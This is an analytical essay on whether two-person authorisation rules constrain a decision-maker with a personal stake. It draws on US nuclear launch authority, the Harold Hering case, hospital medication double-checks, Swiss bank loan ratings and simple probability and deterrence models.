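# Does two-person authorisation constrain a decision-maker whose own position is at stake?

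## What two-person rules do and where they stop

A two-person rule, also called dual control or the four-eyes principle, allows an action only if two authorised people each agree to it or take part in it. Banks, armed forces, laboratories and governments apply such rules to actions that are dangerous, costly or hard to undo. The initiator is the person who wants the action and asks for approval, and the second signatory is the other person whose agreement the rule requires.

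The usual argument for two-person rules is that two people rarely make the same error, or plan the same crime, at the same time. That argument is weaker when either person stands to lose office, liberty, money or reputation by the outcome, because the second person may then agree for reasons unrelated to whether the action is right.

Some two-person rules rely on equipment. Under a dual key, neither holder can act without the other. For example, a bank vault has two locks, and different employees carry the keys. Governments have also used dual keys with each other. In 1963 Canada accepted American nuclear warheads for its Bomarc missiles on condition of dual-key control.

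The four-eyes principle, as banks and public offices practise it, is mostly procedural. One employee prepares a payment or contract and a colleague approves it. Software may enforce this separation of roles, but it cannot make the colleague read the file. Countersignature is a legal requirement that a second official sign a leader's act, as South Korea's constitution requires for its president. An act without that signature is legally defective, but people can still carry it out.

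All these rules can be used to authenticate an order, catch a mistake or veto a wrongful act, and a rule that works well for one of these purposes may not work at all for the others. To authenticate an order, the second person compares codes or signatures to confirm that it came from the person entitled to give it, and needs no opinion on the order itself. Catching a mistake takes more, since the second person has to know the work and check the facts afresh, but the initiator normally wants the mistake caught. To veto an act, the second person has to judge it on its merits and then refuse an initiator who knows what the act is, wants it anyway and will resent the refusal. A decision-maker's personal interest in the outcome mainly makes the veto harder to exercise.

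Military definitions of the rule do not separate these jobs. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), since replaced by *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), gives the aim as stopping anyone acting alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon or carrying out an "unauthorized procedure" on it. A separate U.S. Air Force safety rule requires almost any operation with a nuclear weapon to have at least two authorised people present who can detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. That covers sabotage by one member of the pair as well as mistakes. But "unauthorised" here means contrary to orders and procedures, so a launch the president has properly ordered is authorised, whatever his reasons.

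### A launch order, step by step

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the American launch procedure from public documents and interviews with former officials. Some details rest on press reports because the government keeps much of the system secret. The sequence is roughly as follows.

1. Somebody raises the question of a strike. If an attack seems to be on its way, infrared satellites detect the launch, and ground radars can confirm it about ten minutes after the missiles leave. The warning system compares two kinds of sensor for this reason, but that is a check on information, and the president may act before the radars report. If there is no attack, the president can raise the question himself. Neither route needs a second person's consent.

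2. Advisers join an emergency conference. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably explain the options. The president may ignore the advice or never ask for it. No second consent.

3. The president chooses a strike plan from the "black book", a set of prepared options in the briefcase that a military aide carries near him at all times. He can also ask for a new plan if there is time. He decides alone.

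4. The president proves who he is by giving a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, a code from a card known as the "biscuit". A second party takes part here, but only to confirm his identity.

5. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the plan, the launch time, and codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. This could take one minute. The officers handle the order, but their approval is not a condition of it.

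6. Missile crews on land receive the message. Each crew has two officers, who compare the codes with a sealed card from a locked safe, enter the plan and turn their keys at the same moment. The key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. This step needs two people, and it needs a second crew as well.

7. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to take out the key that firing requires. The launch itself reportedly takes four officers.

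Land-based missiles could leave their silos within two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles would be ready in about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall either kind once launched.

On land, five two-officer crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would still go ahead if six officers refused. This is true if the six make up three whole crews, but four officers could prevent the launch if each belonged to a different crew, because only one crew would be left to vote. The system therefore protects well against one crew launching on its own, but it doesn't let one crew with doubts stop the others.

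### The president stands outside the rule

Two people first have to agree at the crew level, where they must agree that the order is genuine. Above them, the president has sole authority, meaning that he can give a valid order without anyone else's consent. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, states that he doesn't need the agreement of his military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule him. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. In Radiolab's radio documentary *Nukes* (2017), an interviewer asked William Perry, defense secretary from 1994 to 1997, whether a president could launch if everybody in the room thought it was a bad idea, and Perry said yes.

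The history suggests that leaving the president out of the two-person rule was not an oversight. Both his sole authority and the crews' two keys came from a fear that subordinates would act on their own. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, Harry Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission, and in 1948 the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the president. Dwight Eisenhower then gave commanders authority to use the weapons in some emergencies if they could not reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a commander in that position could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents gradually withdrew the commanders' authority. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher counts sole authority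 among the measures meant to stop rogue commanders. On that view, the president's role was to restrain commanders, and the designers saw no need to restrain him too.

Speed was the other reason. In a 2019 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn trace the present procedure to the Cold War fear of a surprise attack and note that no statute limits the president's power. In such an attack, the president would have about ten minutes or less to decide, and a second signatory who was asleep, unreachable or undecided could use up all of that time. This argument is much weaker when the president wants to strike first and no missiles are on the way, and several proposals to involve a second person in the decision are based on that difference.

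Former officials object that the president is less free than this account implies. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would respond to an unexpected order by asking what was going on and why the president was thinking about nuclear weapons. He would not say no, but would say that he needed more information. Officers also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. Gronlund (2025), in *Modify the US Policy of Sole Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons*, adds that Pentagon lawyers would examine any new first-strike option a president proposed.

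These obstacles are real, but they are much weaker than a required second signature. The law of armed conflict requires a strike to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish military targets from civilians, but it does not require the president to have good motives. Lawyers have already reviewed the prepared options, so a president who picked one of them in a genuine crisis would give his officers little to object to. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. All of this is what former officials think would happen, and the one recent story of an actual refusal is very weak evidence. In April 2026 a former CIA officer claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Donald Trump from using the nuclear codes. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reported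 that nobody had corroborated the claim and that the White House called it false.

### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, was training in California to become a missile launch officer. He told Radiolab that he was completely satisfied with the checks on the crews. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the same period, later said that he had found a way to launch missiles without authorisation, so the checks may have been weaker than Hering believed. A class discussion of pre-emptive strikes troubled Hering. The course had covered every safeguard at the bottom of the chain of command but none at the top. After class he asked what check there was on the president, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

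Hering wrote that he might one day have to launch on "an invalid, unlawful order". He said he would turn his key, but with a conflict of conscience, because he would be placing blind faith in one man's judgement, and that man's health, personality and politics might all affect the order. The Air Force took him out of training about six days before he was due to graduate, and his superiors told him he had no "need to know". An officer hearing his case offered to tear up the question and forget the matter, but Hering declined. He then lost his expected promotion to lieutenant colonel, his flight pay and his security clearance, and the Air Force retired him after his appeals ran out. He drove trucks and later worked as a counsellor for the Salvation Army. He told Ron Rosenbaum, for Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), that he regretted losing the promotion but would ask the question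 again.

General Russell Dougherty, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, gave the Air Force's version. He wrote that Hering kept promising to turn his key and then adding conditions, such as that he had to think the order legal or the launch a moral necessity. Hering flatly denied having said this. The Air Force removed him whether he wanted to keep a veto for himself, as Dougherty claimed, or was asking whether anybody else had one, so the dispute matters less than it seems to. A launch officer could safely question whether an order was authentic, but Hering's career ended when he went further.

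One argument for running a missile force this way is that deterrence fails if the other side doubts that the United States will respond, as Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001, explained to Radiolab. Crews who weighed each order on its merits would create such doubts. But this also means that launch crews cannot be the ones who stop an unfit president, and Rosenbaum's question of who authenticates the authenticator has to be answered higher up, if at all.

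### Whose position is at stake

A personal stake is what a decision-maker personally gains or loses from the decision, such as office, liberty, wealth, reputation or life. How well a two-person rule constrains the decision depends largely on who has such a stake.

Sometimes the outcome threatens only the initiator, as it did Richard Nixon in the summer of 1974. As the Watergate investigations closed in, he told two congressmen that he could go into the next room and pick up a telephone, and in 20 minutes 60 million people would be dead. (Rosenbaum gives 25 minutes and 70 million.) Nixon was about to lose the presidency, while the officers in the silos would keep their posts whoever held it. Where a rule does require a second signature, a signatory whose post is similarly safe can still judge independently. The open questions are what the initiator will try and how he will get round a refusal.

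In other cases the initiator is secure and only the second signatory has something to lose. For example, a junior official may have to approve a superior's contract and expect dismissal for refusing. Fear usually pushes such a person towards approval, but an official who fears prosecution for signing may refuse a sound proposal.

A two-person rule is least reliable when the same event threatens both people. A president and a minister may both face trial if their government falls, or two executives may both hold shares whose value depends on one product release. Both people must still sign, but they may have the same interest in doing so. But a shared danger does not always give them a shared interest in the action. The minister might do better by refusing and making peace with the next government.

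### What counts as constraint

A two-person rule constrains an initiator if the need for a second person's agreement prevents, delays or changes an action the initiator would have taken alone, or deters them from attempting it. By this test, three missile crews who refuse to launch do not constrain the initiator if two other crews vote to launch. Kehler's questions would be a constraint if they delayed a strike that would otherwise have gone ahead at once, and so would a legal objection that led the president to choose a smaller target.

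Delaying or changing an action does not always constrain the person who initiated it. An hour's delay matters a lot if it lets other people find out and object, but hardly at all if the initiator just waits. An initiator who expects to bargain may ask for more than he wants, then appear to compromise by accepting his real aim. The rule also fails to prevent an outcome if he reaches it by another route that the rule does not cover.

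Actions that nobody attempts are the hardest to count because they leave no refusal on record. Suppose a second signatory has approved all of a hundred requests. She may be approving them without forming her own judgement, or the initiator may know her standards and have dropped the requests she would have turned down. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the rule works. Finding out requires knowing what initiators do when no second signature is required or when the second signatory changes.

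## How much a second judgement adds

Honest people with nothing at stake still make mistakes, so the natural baseline for a two-person rule is two fallible reviewers who both want the right answer. The second reviewer will stop some bad actions that the first approved, and some good ones too. The number of each depends on how often each reviewer errs and how often both err on the same case.

### Requiring both approvals or either one

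*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways of arranging a pair of fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, which is a two-person rule, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau approves it and then a higher bureau does too. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm turns down can go to another, and either firm can carry it out. Sah and Stiglitz had planned economies and markets in mind. They deliberately left out incentives, so the reviewers in their model make only honest errors.

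Suppose each reviewer accepts a given project with probability a, and their errors are independent. The hierarchy, in which both must accept, approves the project with probability a². The polyarchy, in which either can accept, approves it with probability 1 − (1 − a)². If each reviewer accepts a good project 90% of the time, the hierarchy approves it 81% of the time and the polyarchy 99%. If each accepts a bad project 10% of the time, the figures are 1% and 19%. So a two-person rule approves fewer bad projects and fewer good ones, however one defines good and bad. The two arrangements would give the same results only if the reviewers were faultless.

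The hierarchy and the polyarchy differ only when the reviewers disagree about a project. The hierarchy, which is the two-person rule, refuses these disputed projects, and the polyarchy accepts them. The two-person rule is therefore better if the disputed projects do more harm than good on average. When good and bad projects are equally common and the gains and losses are the same size, this happens if a reviewer is more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one.

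The same reasoning shows when a second reviewer is worth adding. Suppose that 90 of every 100 proposals are good and that each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. One reviewer alone approves 81 good proposals and one bad one. A second, independent reviewer would stop, on average, 0.9 of the bad proposals and 8.1 of the good ones. The second signature is therefore worth requiring only if a bad action does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good, which is easily true of a wrongful missile launch but not of a wrong order for office furniture.

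### When both make the same mistake

Independent errors are a generous assumption. Let p be the probability that each reviewer wrongly approves a bad action, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always err together. The probability that both approve the bad action is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer approves a bad action with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both approve it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the risk if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra risk from their tendency to err on the same cases. With p = 0.1, both reviewers approve 1% of bad actions if ρ is 0 and 5.5% if ρ is 0.5.

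Good actions work the other way round, because one refusal is enough to stop them. If each reviewer wrongly refuses a good action with probability q, and ρ is again the correlation between their errors, the probability that at least one refuses is

2q − [q² + ρq(1 − q)]

The table gives both results for reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time.

| Reviewers | Bad actions approved | Good actions refused |
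|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two, ρ = 0 | 1% | 19% |
| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Two, ρ = 1 | 10% | 10% |

Correlation reduces the number of wrong approvals the second reviewer prevents and the number of wrong refusals she causes in the same proportion. At ρ = 0.5, both are half what they would be with an independent reviewer. A correlated second reviewer is therefore no worse than none, apart from the time she takes. But people who think the rule lets through one bad action in 100 may take risks that they would avoid if they knew it was more than one in 20.

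Two people's errors can be correlated because they had the same training, work for the same boss or think in similar ways. Several checks can also fail at once because they rely on the same information, person or system, which is called common-cause failure. Suppose that in 5% of bad cases a false report deceives everyone who reads it, and that reviewers otherwise err independently, with each wrongly approving 10% of bad actions overall. Two reviewers will then both approve about 5.3% of bad actions, and three will all approve about 5.0%. Adding more reviewers can't bring the rate below 5%, because they all read the same report. A second source of information would help much more, which is why the American warning system compares data from satellites and radars. Two officials who consult the same AI system have the same weakness as two who read the same report.

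The Moore–Shannon theorem, from engineering, is a more hopeful result. It shows that enough unreliable components, suitably arranged, can form a completely reliable system. Sah (1991) discusses it as a rough analogy for organisations, but points out that this requires an infinite number of components, which to an economist means an infinite cost. The theorem also assumes that the components fail independently.

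### When the second reviewer works less hard

So far p has been a fixed property of each reviewer, but it may rise when there are two of them. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, discussed this sort of effect in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Experts had urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001, and Sagan gave three reasons why that might make the facilities less secure. New guards may create a new common failure, for example if one of them is working with the thieves. Guards may also do less because they assume somebody else will deal with a problem, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

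Evidence for these mechanisms at nuclear sites is limited. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common failures. A simulation can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is at a real power station. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit. Bunn notes that Sagan accepted this.

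Shirking is the mechanism that carries over most easily from guards to signatures. An initiator may prepare a file less carefully because a colleague will check it, while the colleague skims it, assuming the initiator has already checked it. This can happen even if neither is lazy, because both may have other work and each is relying on someone who is usually right.

The reduction in effort would have to be fairly large to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. One careful reviewer who wrongly approves 10% of bad actions does as well as two independent reviewers who each wrongly approve about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10. If the pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than the single careful reviewer once each wrongly approves more than about 17%. So reduced effort and correlated error are more harmful together than either is alone.

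Reviewers may also relax for good reasons. When Sah and Stiglitz let the reviewers in their model choose how strict to be, those in the hierarchy were less strict than those in the polyarchy. The first reviewer in the hierarchy knows that someone will recheck whatever she accepts, and the second knows that every project she sees has already passed once. Both choose the level of strictness that earns the organisation the most, so they are not shirking. A manager therefore cannot assume that a reviewer will be as strict in a pair as she is when working alone.

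### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require one nurse to check a drug that another is about to give. Neither nurse gains anything from a wrong dose, so this comes close to the baseline of two people with no stake in a bad outcome. If two-person rules work as well as they would if the two people's errors were independent, the benefit should be visible in hospitals.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched five databases and found 13 relevant studies. Ten were observational, two were randomised trials and one was a randomised trial in a simulated setting. The review rated only three as good quality. One of these found an association between double-checking and significantly fewer errors, another found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the rule. Across the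 studies, staff carried out the required double-check for between 52% and 97% of doses. None of the 13 studies measured whether double-checking changed harm to patients. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient, as had Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012) in *Double checking the administration of medicines*.

The best-known trial found a small benefit from a second check. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one of them checked the drug and 2.12 when two did, so it took more than 1,100 double-checks to prevent one error. The trial's researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically, according to *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey of nurses who give cancer drugs.

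Data from a children's hospital in Sydney are much more detailed. Between April and September 2016, trained observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how a colleague checked it. A reviewer who did not know about the checks then compared the observations with the patients' charts to find errors.

The hospital required independent double-checks for most drugs, meaning that the nurse who prepared the dose must not tell the second nurse what to expect. Its policy explained this in detail, with a flow chart. Of the 3,563 doses that needed an independent double-check, 36 got one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a "primed" check, in which the first nurse told the second nurse at least some of what she was supposed to verify. The remaining 231 got an incomplete check or none.

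The primed checks made no detectable difference. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. These rates are far higher than in the earlier trial, at least partly because the count included every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a useful benefit remains possible. The comparison group was small, as only 231 doses lacked a proper check.

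Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital left the choice to them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for the rest. One explanation is that nurses asked for help when they were unsure and that their colleagues then paid attention. This fits with the finding that less experienced nurses chose to double-check more often. But so did nurses who were not multitasking, and undistracted nurses may make fewer errors with or without a colleague. The analysis adjusted for multitasking but could not adjust for everything that affects how carefully a nurse works.

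The nurses hardly ever checked independently, so these results don't show that independent checks fail. In a separate simulation, researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks and planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. That is a large improvement, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed them. In some pairs, the first nurse raised a concern and the second wrongly reassured her, so a second opinion can also remove a correct doubt.

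The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, defended independent double checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but argued that hospitals should keep using the checks, selectively. This is a reasonable reading of weak evidence, because a hospital that asks for fewer checks may get better ones. In Sydney each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital, and nurses with that much checking to do will find ways to do it quickly.

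More recent work suggests that the difficulty is not confined to one hospital. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles, and warns that a documented double-check may not have been independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation in which health workers gave opioids, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check. A two-person rule can therefore produce two signatures when only one person has judged the decision, even when nobody wants a bad outcome.

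### Formal and real authority

A nurse primed by a colleague knows only what that colleague has told her, and many second signatories are in the same position. The initiator has usually worked on the proposal for weeks, while the signatory may see it for ten minutes. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board has formal authority over a company's plans, but if it knows only what the managers tell it, the managers have the real authority.

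Their model has a superior and a subordinate who can carry out at most one of several projects. At first all the projects look alike, and for each person at least one of them would be very bad. The subordinate finds out what the projects are worth with probability e, and the superior with probability E. Both probabilities rise with effort, and effort is costly. If the superior knows the facts, she picks her own favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α measures how far his choice serves her interests, and it lies above 0 and no higher than 1. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

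EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The superior decides on her own knowledge 20% of the time. In another 72% of cases she approves what the subordinate recommends, so he controls most of the decisions even though she formally makes them all. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

In this model, it is rational for an uninformed superior to rubber-stamp her subordinate's proposal. If she picked a project blindly, she might pick a terrible one, whereas the subordinate's favourite is worth something to her, though less than her own favourite would be. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both give a subordinate more real authority, because they leave the superior less time to investigate. They mention outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the thesis before getting involved and then have little choice but to accept it.

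Aghion and Tirole's model needs two changes before it fits a two-person rule. Their superior can impose her own preferred project, but a second signatory can usually only approve or refuse. The basic model also rules out proposals that are worse than doing nothing, and many of the proposals that matter here are of that kind. Aghion and Tirole briefly consider such proposals and find that if the subordinate has evidence the superior can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows her that the project is not harmful. So even a signatory who knows nothing about a proposal can usefully withhold her signature until she sees proof. She cannot use this power in the same way if the proposer can offer only his word.

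In the model, a superior also investigates more when α is low, because she has more to lose by trusting the subordinate. A signatory who knows that the initiator's interests differ from hers therefore has a reason to look harder. But the initiator may withhold information that would make her investigation easier. In the model, the subordinate shares such information only if the superior's favourite project would give him more than a fraction e of the benefit he would get from his own. If e is 0.9, her project must give him more than 90% of that benefit. As their interests diverge, she needs his information more and he becomes less likely to provide it.

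Closer scrutiny also discourages subordinates from studying the options, because a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him gains less from doing so. This matters for routine business, where a firm depends on its staff for good ideas, but much less for an action that the organisation hopes never to take.

### Loan ratings at six Swiss banks

Some banks use a version of this arrangement for credit ratings. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied 10,568 ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss retail banks proposed for small businesses between 2006 and 2013. A rating either took effect at once or needed a credit officer's approval, depending on the bank's policy, the loan officer's rank and the size of the bank's exposure. About 77% needed approval, and the loan officers could predict which ones would.

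The banks rewarded loan officers, directly or indirectly, for the volume of their lending, so loan officers wanted good ratings for their clients. Credit officers' pay and careers did not depend on volume, though they did depend indirectly on how the loans performed. Credit officers also had the final say on any rating that came to them. In theory, this is a favourable case for the four-eyes principle, since the second signatory had different interests from the first and full power to change the proposal.

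A computer model calculated each rating on a scale from 1 to 8, with 8 the safest. It combined financial data with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on topics such as the quality of the firm's management. The loan officer could then override the result. Brown and colleagues measured how far the officer's answers and overrides moved the rating from what it would have been with average answers and no override.

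Loan officers proposed ratings about 0.2 notches higher when a credit officer had to approve them, after adjustment for the client's finances and other differences. This is equivalent to raising roughly one rating in five by a full notch. Credit officers took back about an eighth of the increase on average. They reversed about one override in six but rarely changed ratings that loan officers had raised through the seven questions. Experienced loan officers seem to have learned this, because they inflated their answers to the questions more than they used overrides.

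On simple averages, loan officers' discretion raised ratings by 0.28 notches where a credit officer had to approve them and by 0.06 where nobody did. Credit officers then lowered the ratings they reviewed by an average of 0.12 notches, to 0.16 above neutral, so the ratings that two people had approved were still more generous than those that one person had set alone. These averages don't adjust for differences between banks, so the gap may have other causes. But Brown and colleagues also found that the approval requirement did not make the ratings more informative.

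The main weakness is that the banks did not assign approval at random. Three of them required it for more than 90% of ratings and two for almost none, so much of the comparison is between banks that may differ in other ways. Only one bank had large numbers of ratings both with and without approval. At that bank, the estimated inflation was 0.16 notches. Once the analysis allowed for the loan officers' experience, the estimate fell to 0.09 and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Credit officers may also have left some of the higher ratings alone because they thought the loan officers knew their clients.

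The result also does not hold for all bank lending. Brown and colleagues contrast it with a 2014 study by Tobias Berg, which found that internal risk management did reduce credit risk in mortgage lending. They suggest that small-business lending is different because loan officers have more discretion and more knowledge that is hard to quantify. If so, a second signatory is more effective when she can check the facts herself than when the case rests on the initiator's impressions.

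The loan officers stood to gain a bonus or a promotion, a small personal stake compared with a prison sentence or the loss of a presidency. Even so, requiring a second signature changed what they told the second signer.

### What a recommendation is worth

Bayes' rule can quantify the damage when an initiator's interests affect what he recommends. Under this rule, the odds in favour of a claim after some evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

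Suppose a second signatory starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an action is justified. The initiator knows the facts, and recommends 90% of justified actions and 10% of unjustified ones. His recommendation is therefore nine times as likely if the action is justified, and hearing it should raise the signatory's estimate from 50% to 90%. A busy signatory can reasonably trust such an initiator.

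Now suppose the initiator's own position is under threat and the action might save it. He still recommends 90% of justified actions, but he also recommends 70% of unjustified ones. The odds that an action he recommends is justified are 90 to 70, or a probability of about 56%. He may know as much as before and describe the action with the same confidence, but the signatory now learns almost nothing from his recommendation, because he would probably have made it even if the action were unjustified.

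She can make up for this with evidence of her own. Suppose she investigates separately, and her findings support 90% of justified actions and 10% of unjustified ones. A favourable finding, added to the threatened initiator's recommendation, raises the probability that the action is justified to about 92%, slightly more than the trusted initiator's word alone gave her. This works only if her errors are independent of what the initiator wants. If he wrote the file she investigates or chose the experts she consults, her finding may only repeat his recommendation. If she approves in return for a benefit or protection, her agreement is worthless as evidence to anybody else.

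Most drastic actions are probably unjustified when first suggested, so even odds are a generous starting assumption. If only one in ten is justified, the trusted initiator's recommendation raises the probability to 50%. The threatened initiator's raises it to only 12.5%, so a signatory who approved on that recommendation alone would be wrong seven times out of eight.

These calculations assume that she knows how much the threat has changed his behaviour. He has a strong reason to hide the change, and his earlier record may falsely reassure her, because he built it when his position was not at stake. If she starts from even odds that an action is justified and still treats his recommendations as 90% reliable, she will expect 10 of every 100 actions he recommends to be unjustified, when the true number is about 44.

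## How a threatened position changes what the initiator will attempt

A threat to the initiator's position makes his recommendations less reliable and changes which actions he proposes. An official who expects to keep his job has little reason to risk it on a wild scheme, but one who expects to lose it next month may find the same scheme attractive. The second signatory may then receive a request that a secure official would probably not have made.

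### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who is about to lose office gambles for resurrection by taking a risk that is bad for everyone else but offers the leader a chance of staying. Economists used the phrase for insolvent American savings banks in the 1980s. The owners of such a bank had already lost their own money, so they would keep the winnings from a risky loan while the deposit insurer bore most of the losses.

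Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war. They treat a head of state as an agent who is supposed to act for the voters but knows much more than they do about how a foreign conflict is likely to turn out. He also knows whether he is adventurous or timid by temperament, and they do not. Voters' attempts to control leaders despite knowing less can give some leaders a reason to take risks.

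Suppose a war is going badly and the leader is sure that voters will remove him if he settles. If he fights on, he has a one in five chance of a victory that would keep him in office. A bigger defeat leaves him no worse off than settling, because the voters can do nothing worse than remove him. Fighting on therefore raises his chance of staying in office from zero to 20%, even if the country would on average lose far more than by settling. The same prospect of removal that can make a leader cautious about starting a war can also make him reckless once he is losing it.

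German leaders in the First World War believed signing a peace agreement would end their hold on power. In 1917 they resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. But the navy had also promised the submarines would defeat Britain within months, so it is hard to say how much the leaders' own position mattered.

### Adding a second signatory

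A small model shows what changes when the leader needs somebody else's agreement. The numbers are illustrative.

The initiator keeps office with probability s₀ if he does nothing and s₁ if the act goes through. Office and safety from punishment are together worth 100 to him, and losing them is worth 0. He gives the harm the act does to other people a weight of 10, so he would accept that harm for a rise of more than 10 percentage points in his chance of keeping office. The second signatory refuses with probability r. If she refuses, he is certain to lose office, so he loses the 100s₀ he could have expected by doing nothing.

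Trying is worth (1 − r)(100s₁ − 10) to him. He will try if this is more than 100s₀, which is true when

r < 1 − 100s₀ / (100s₁ − 10)

The right-hand side is the refusal probability at which the rule starts to deter him.

A threatened leader might have a 10% chance of keeping office if he does nothing and a 40% chance if the act goes through. Doing nothing is worth 10 to him and a completed act is worth 30, so he will try unless the second signatory is at least 67% likely to refuse. A more secure leader might have a 60% chance if he does nothing and a 90% chance if the act goes through. Doing nothing is worth 60 to him and a completed act is worth 80, so a 25% chance of refusal is enough to deter him.

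The act raises both leaders' chances by the same 30 points. If neither needed a second signature, each would gain 20 by going ahead. They differ only in how much they would lose from a refusal. The table shows how the result changes with the leader's position.

| Chance of keeping office if he does nothing | Chance if the act goes through | Refusal probability needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 100% |
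| 5% | 35% | 80% |
| 10% | 40% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 25% |

A leader who is certain to lose office, as Richard Nixon nearly was in the summer of 1974, will attempt the action unless the second signatory is certain to refuse. A leader with at least a 90% chance of staying in office never attempts it, even if no second signatory is required, because it could raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points.

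Now suppose the second signatory would refuse half the time. The leader with a 60% chance never asks her, so the rule prevents his act completely. The leader with a 10% chance does ask, and she stops him half the time. The rule deters a leader less when he has less to lose, but it can still block him, because she is just as likely to refuse him as anyone else. She has to actually refuse a desperate leader, though, because the possibility of refusal is no longer enough to deter him.

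This can make the rule's record misleading. Suppose 100 leaders each have one opportunity to carry out a harmful act. Ninety have a 60% chance of keeping office if they do nothing, ten have a 10% chance, and the act would again raise each leader's chance by 30 percentage points. Without the rule, all 100 would act. With a signatory who refuses half the time, only the ten threatened leaders try and five succeed, so the rule prevents 95 harmful acts. An auditor who saw only the ten requests would conclude that the rule fails half the time. But someone who relied on years without a request under secure leaders would overestimate how well the rule would restrain a threatened one.

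There is little evidence on what r would be in a real crisis. UMass Amherst reported a 2025 survey that asked people to imagine receiving an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city. Forty-two per cent said they would refuse, 44% said they would comply, and 14% gave another answer. An r of 0.42 would deter the leader with a 60% chance but not the one with a 10% chance. This is a very rough guide, since respondents may not do what they say they would, and imagining an order is quite different from receiving one from a president in person.

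### What a refused request costs

In the model, a refusal ends the initiator's career. A failed attempt can do so in practice, as it did for South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol after he declared martial law in December 2024. But many requests are private. If the second signatory refuses and tells no one, the initiator is no worse off for having asked. He will then ask whenever the completed act is worth more to him than doing nothing, even if she is very likely to refuse. In these cases, the rule doesn't deter even secure leaders from asking, and can only block the act if the second signatory refuses.

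Between these extremes, if a refusal reduces the more secure leader's chance of survival from 60% to 54%, the refusal probability needed to deter him rises from 25% to 77%. A two-person rule is therefore a stronger deterrent if it requires the signatory to record refused requests and report them to somebody outside the room, because asking is then riskier.

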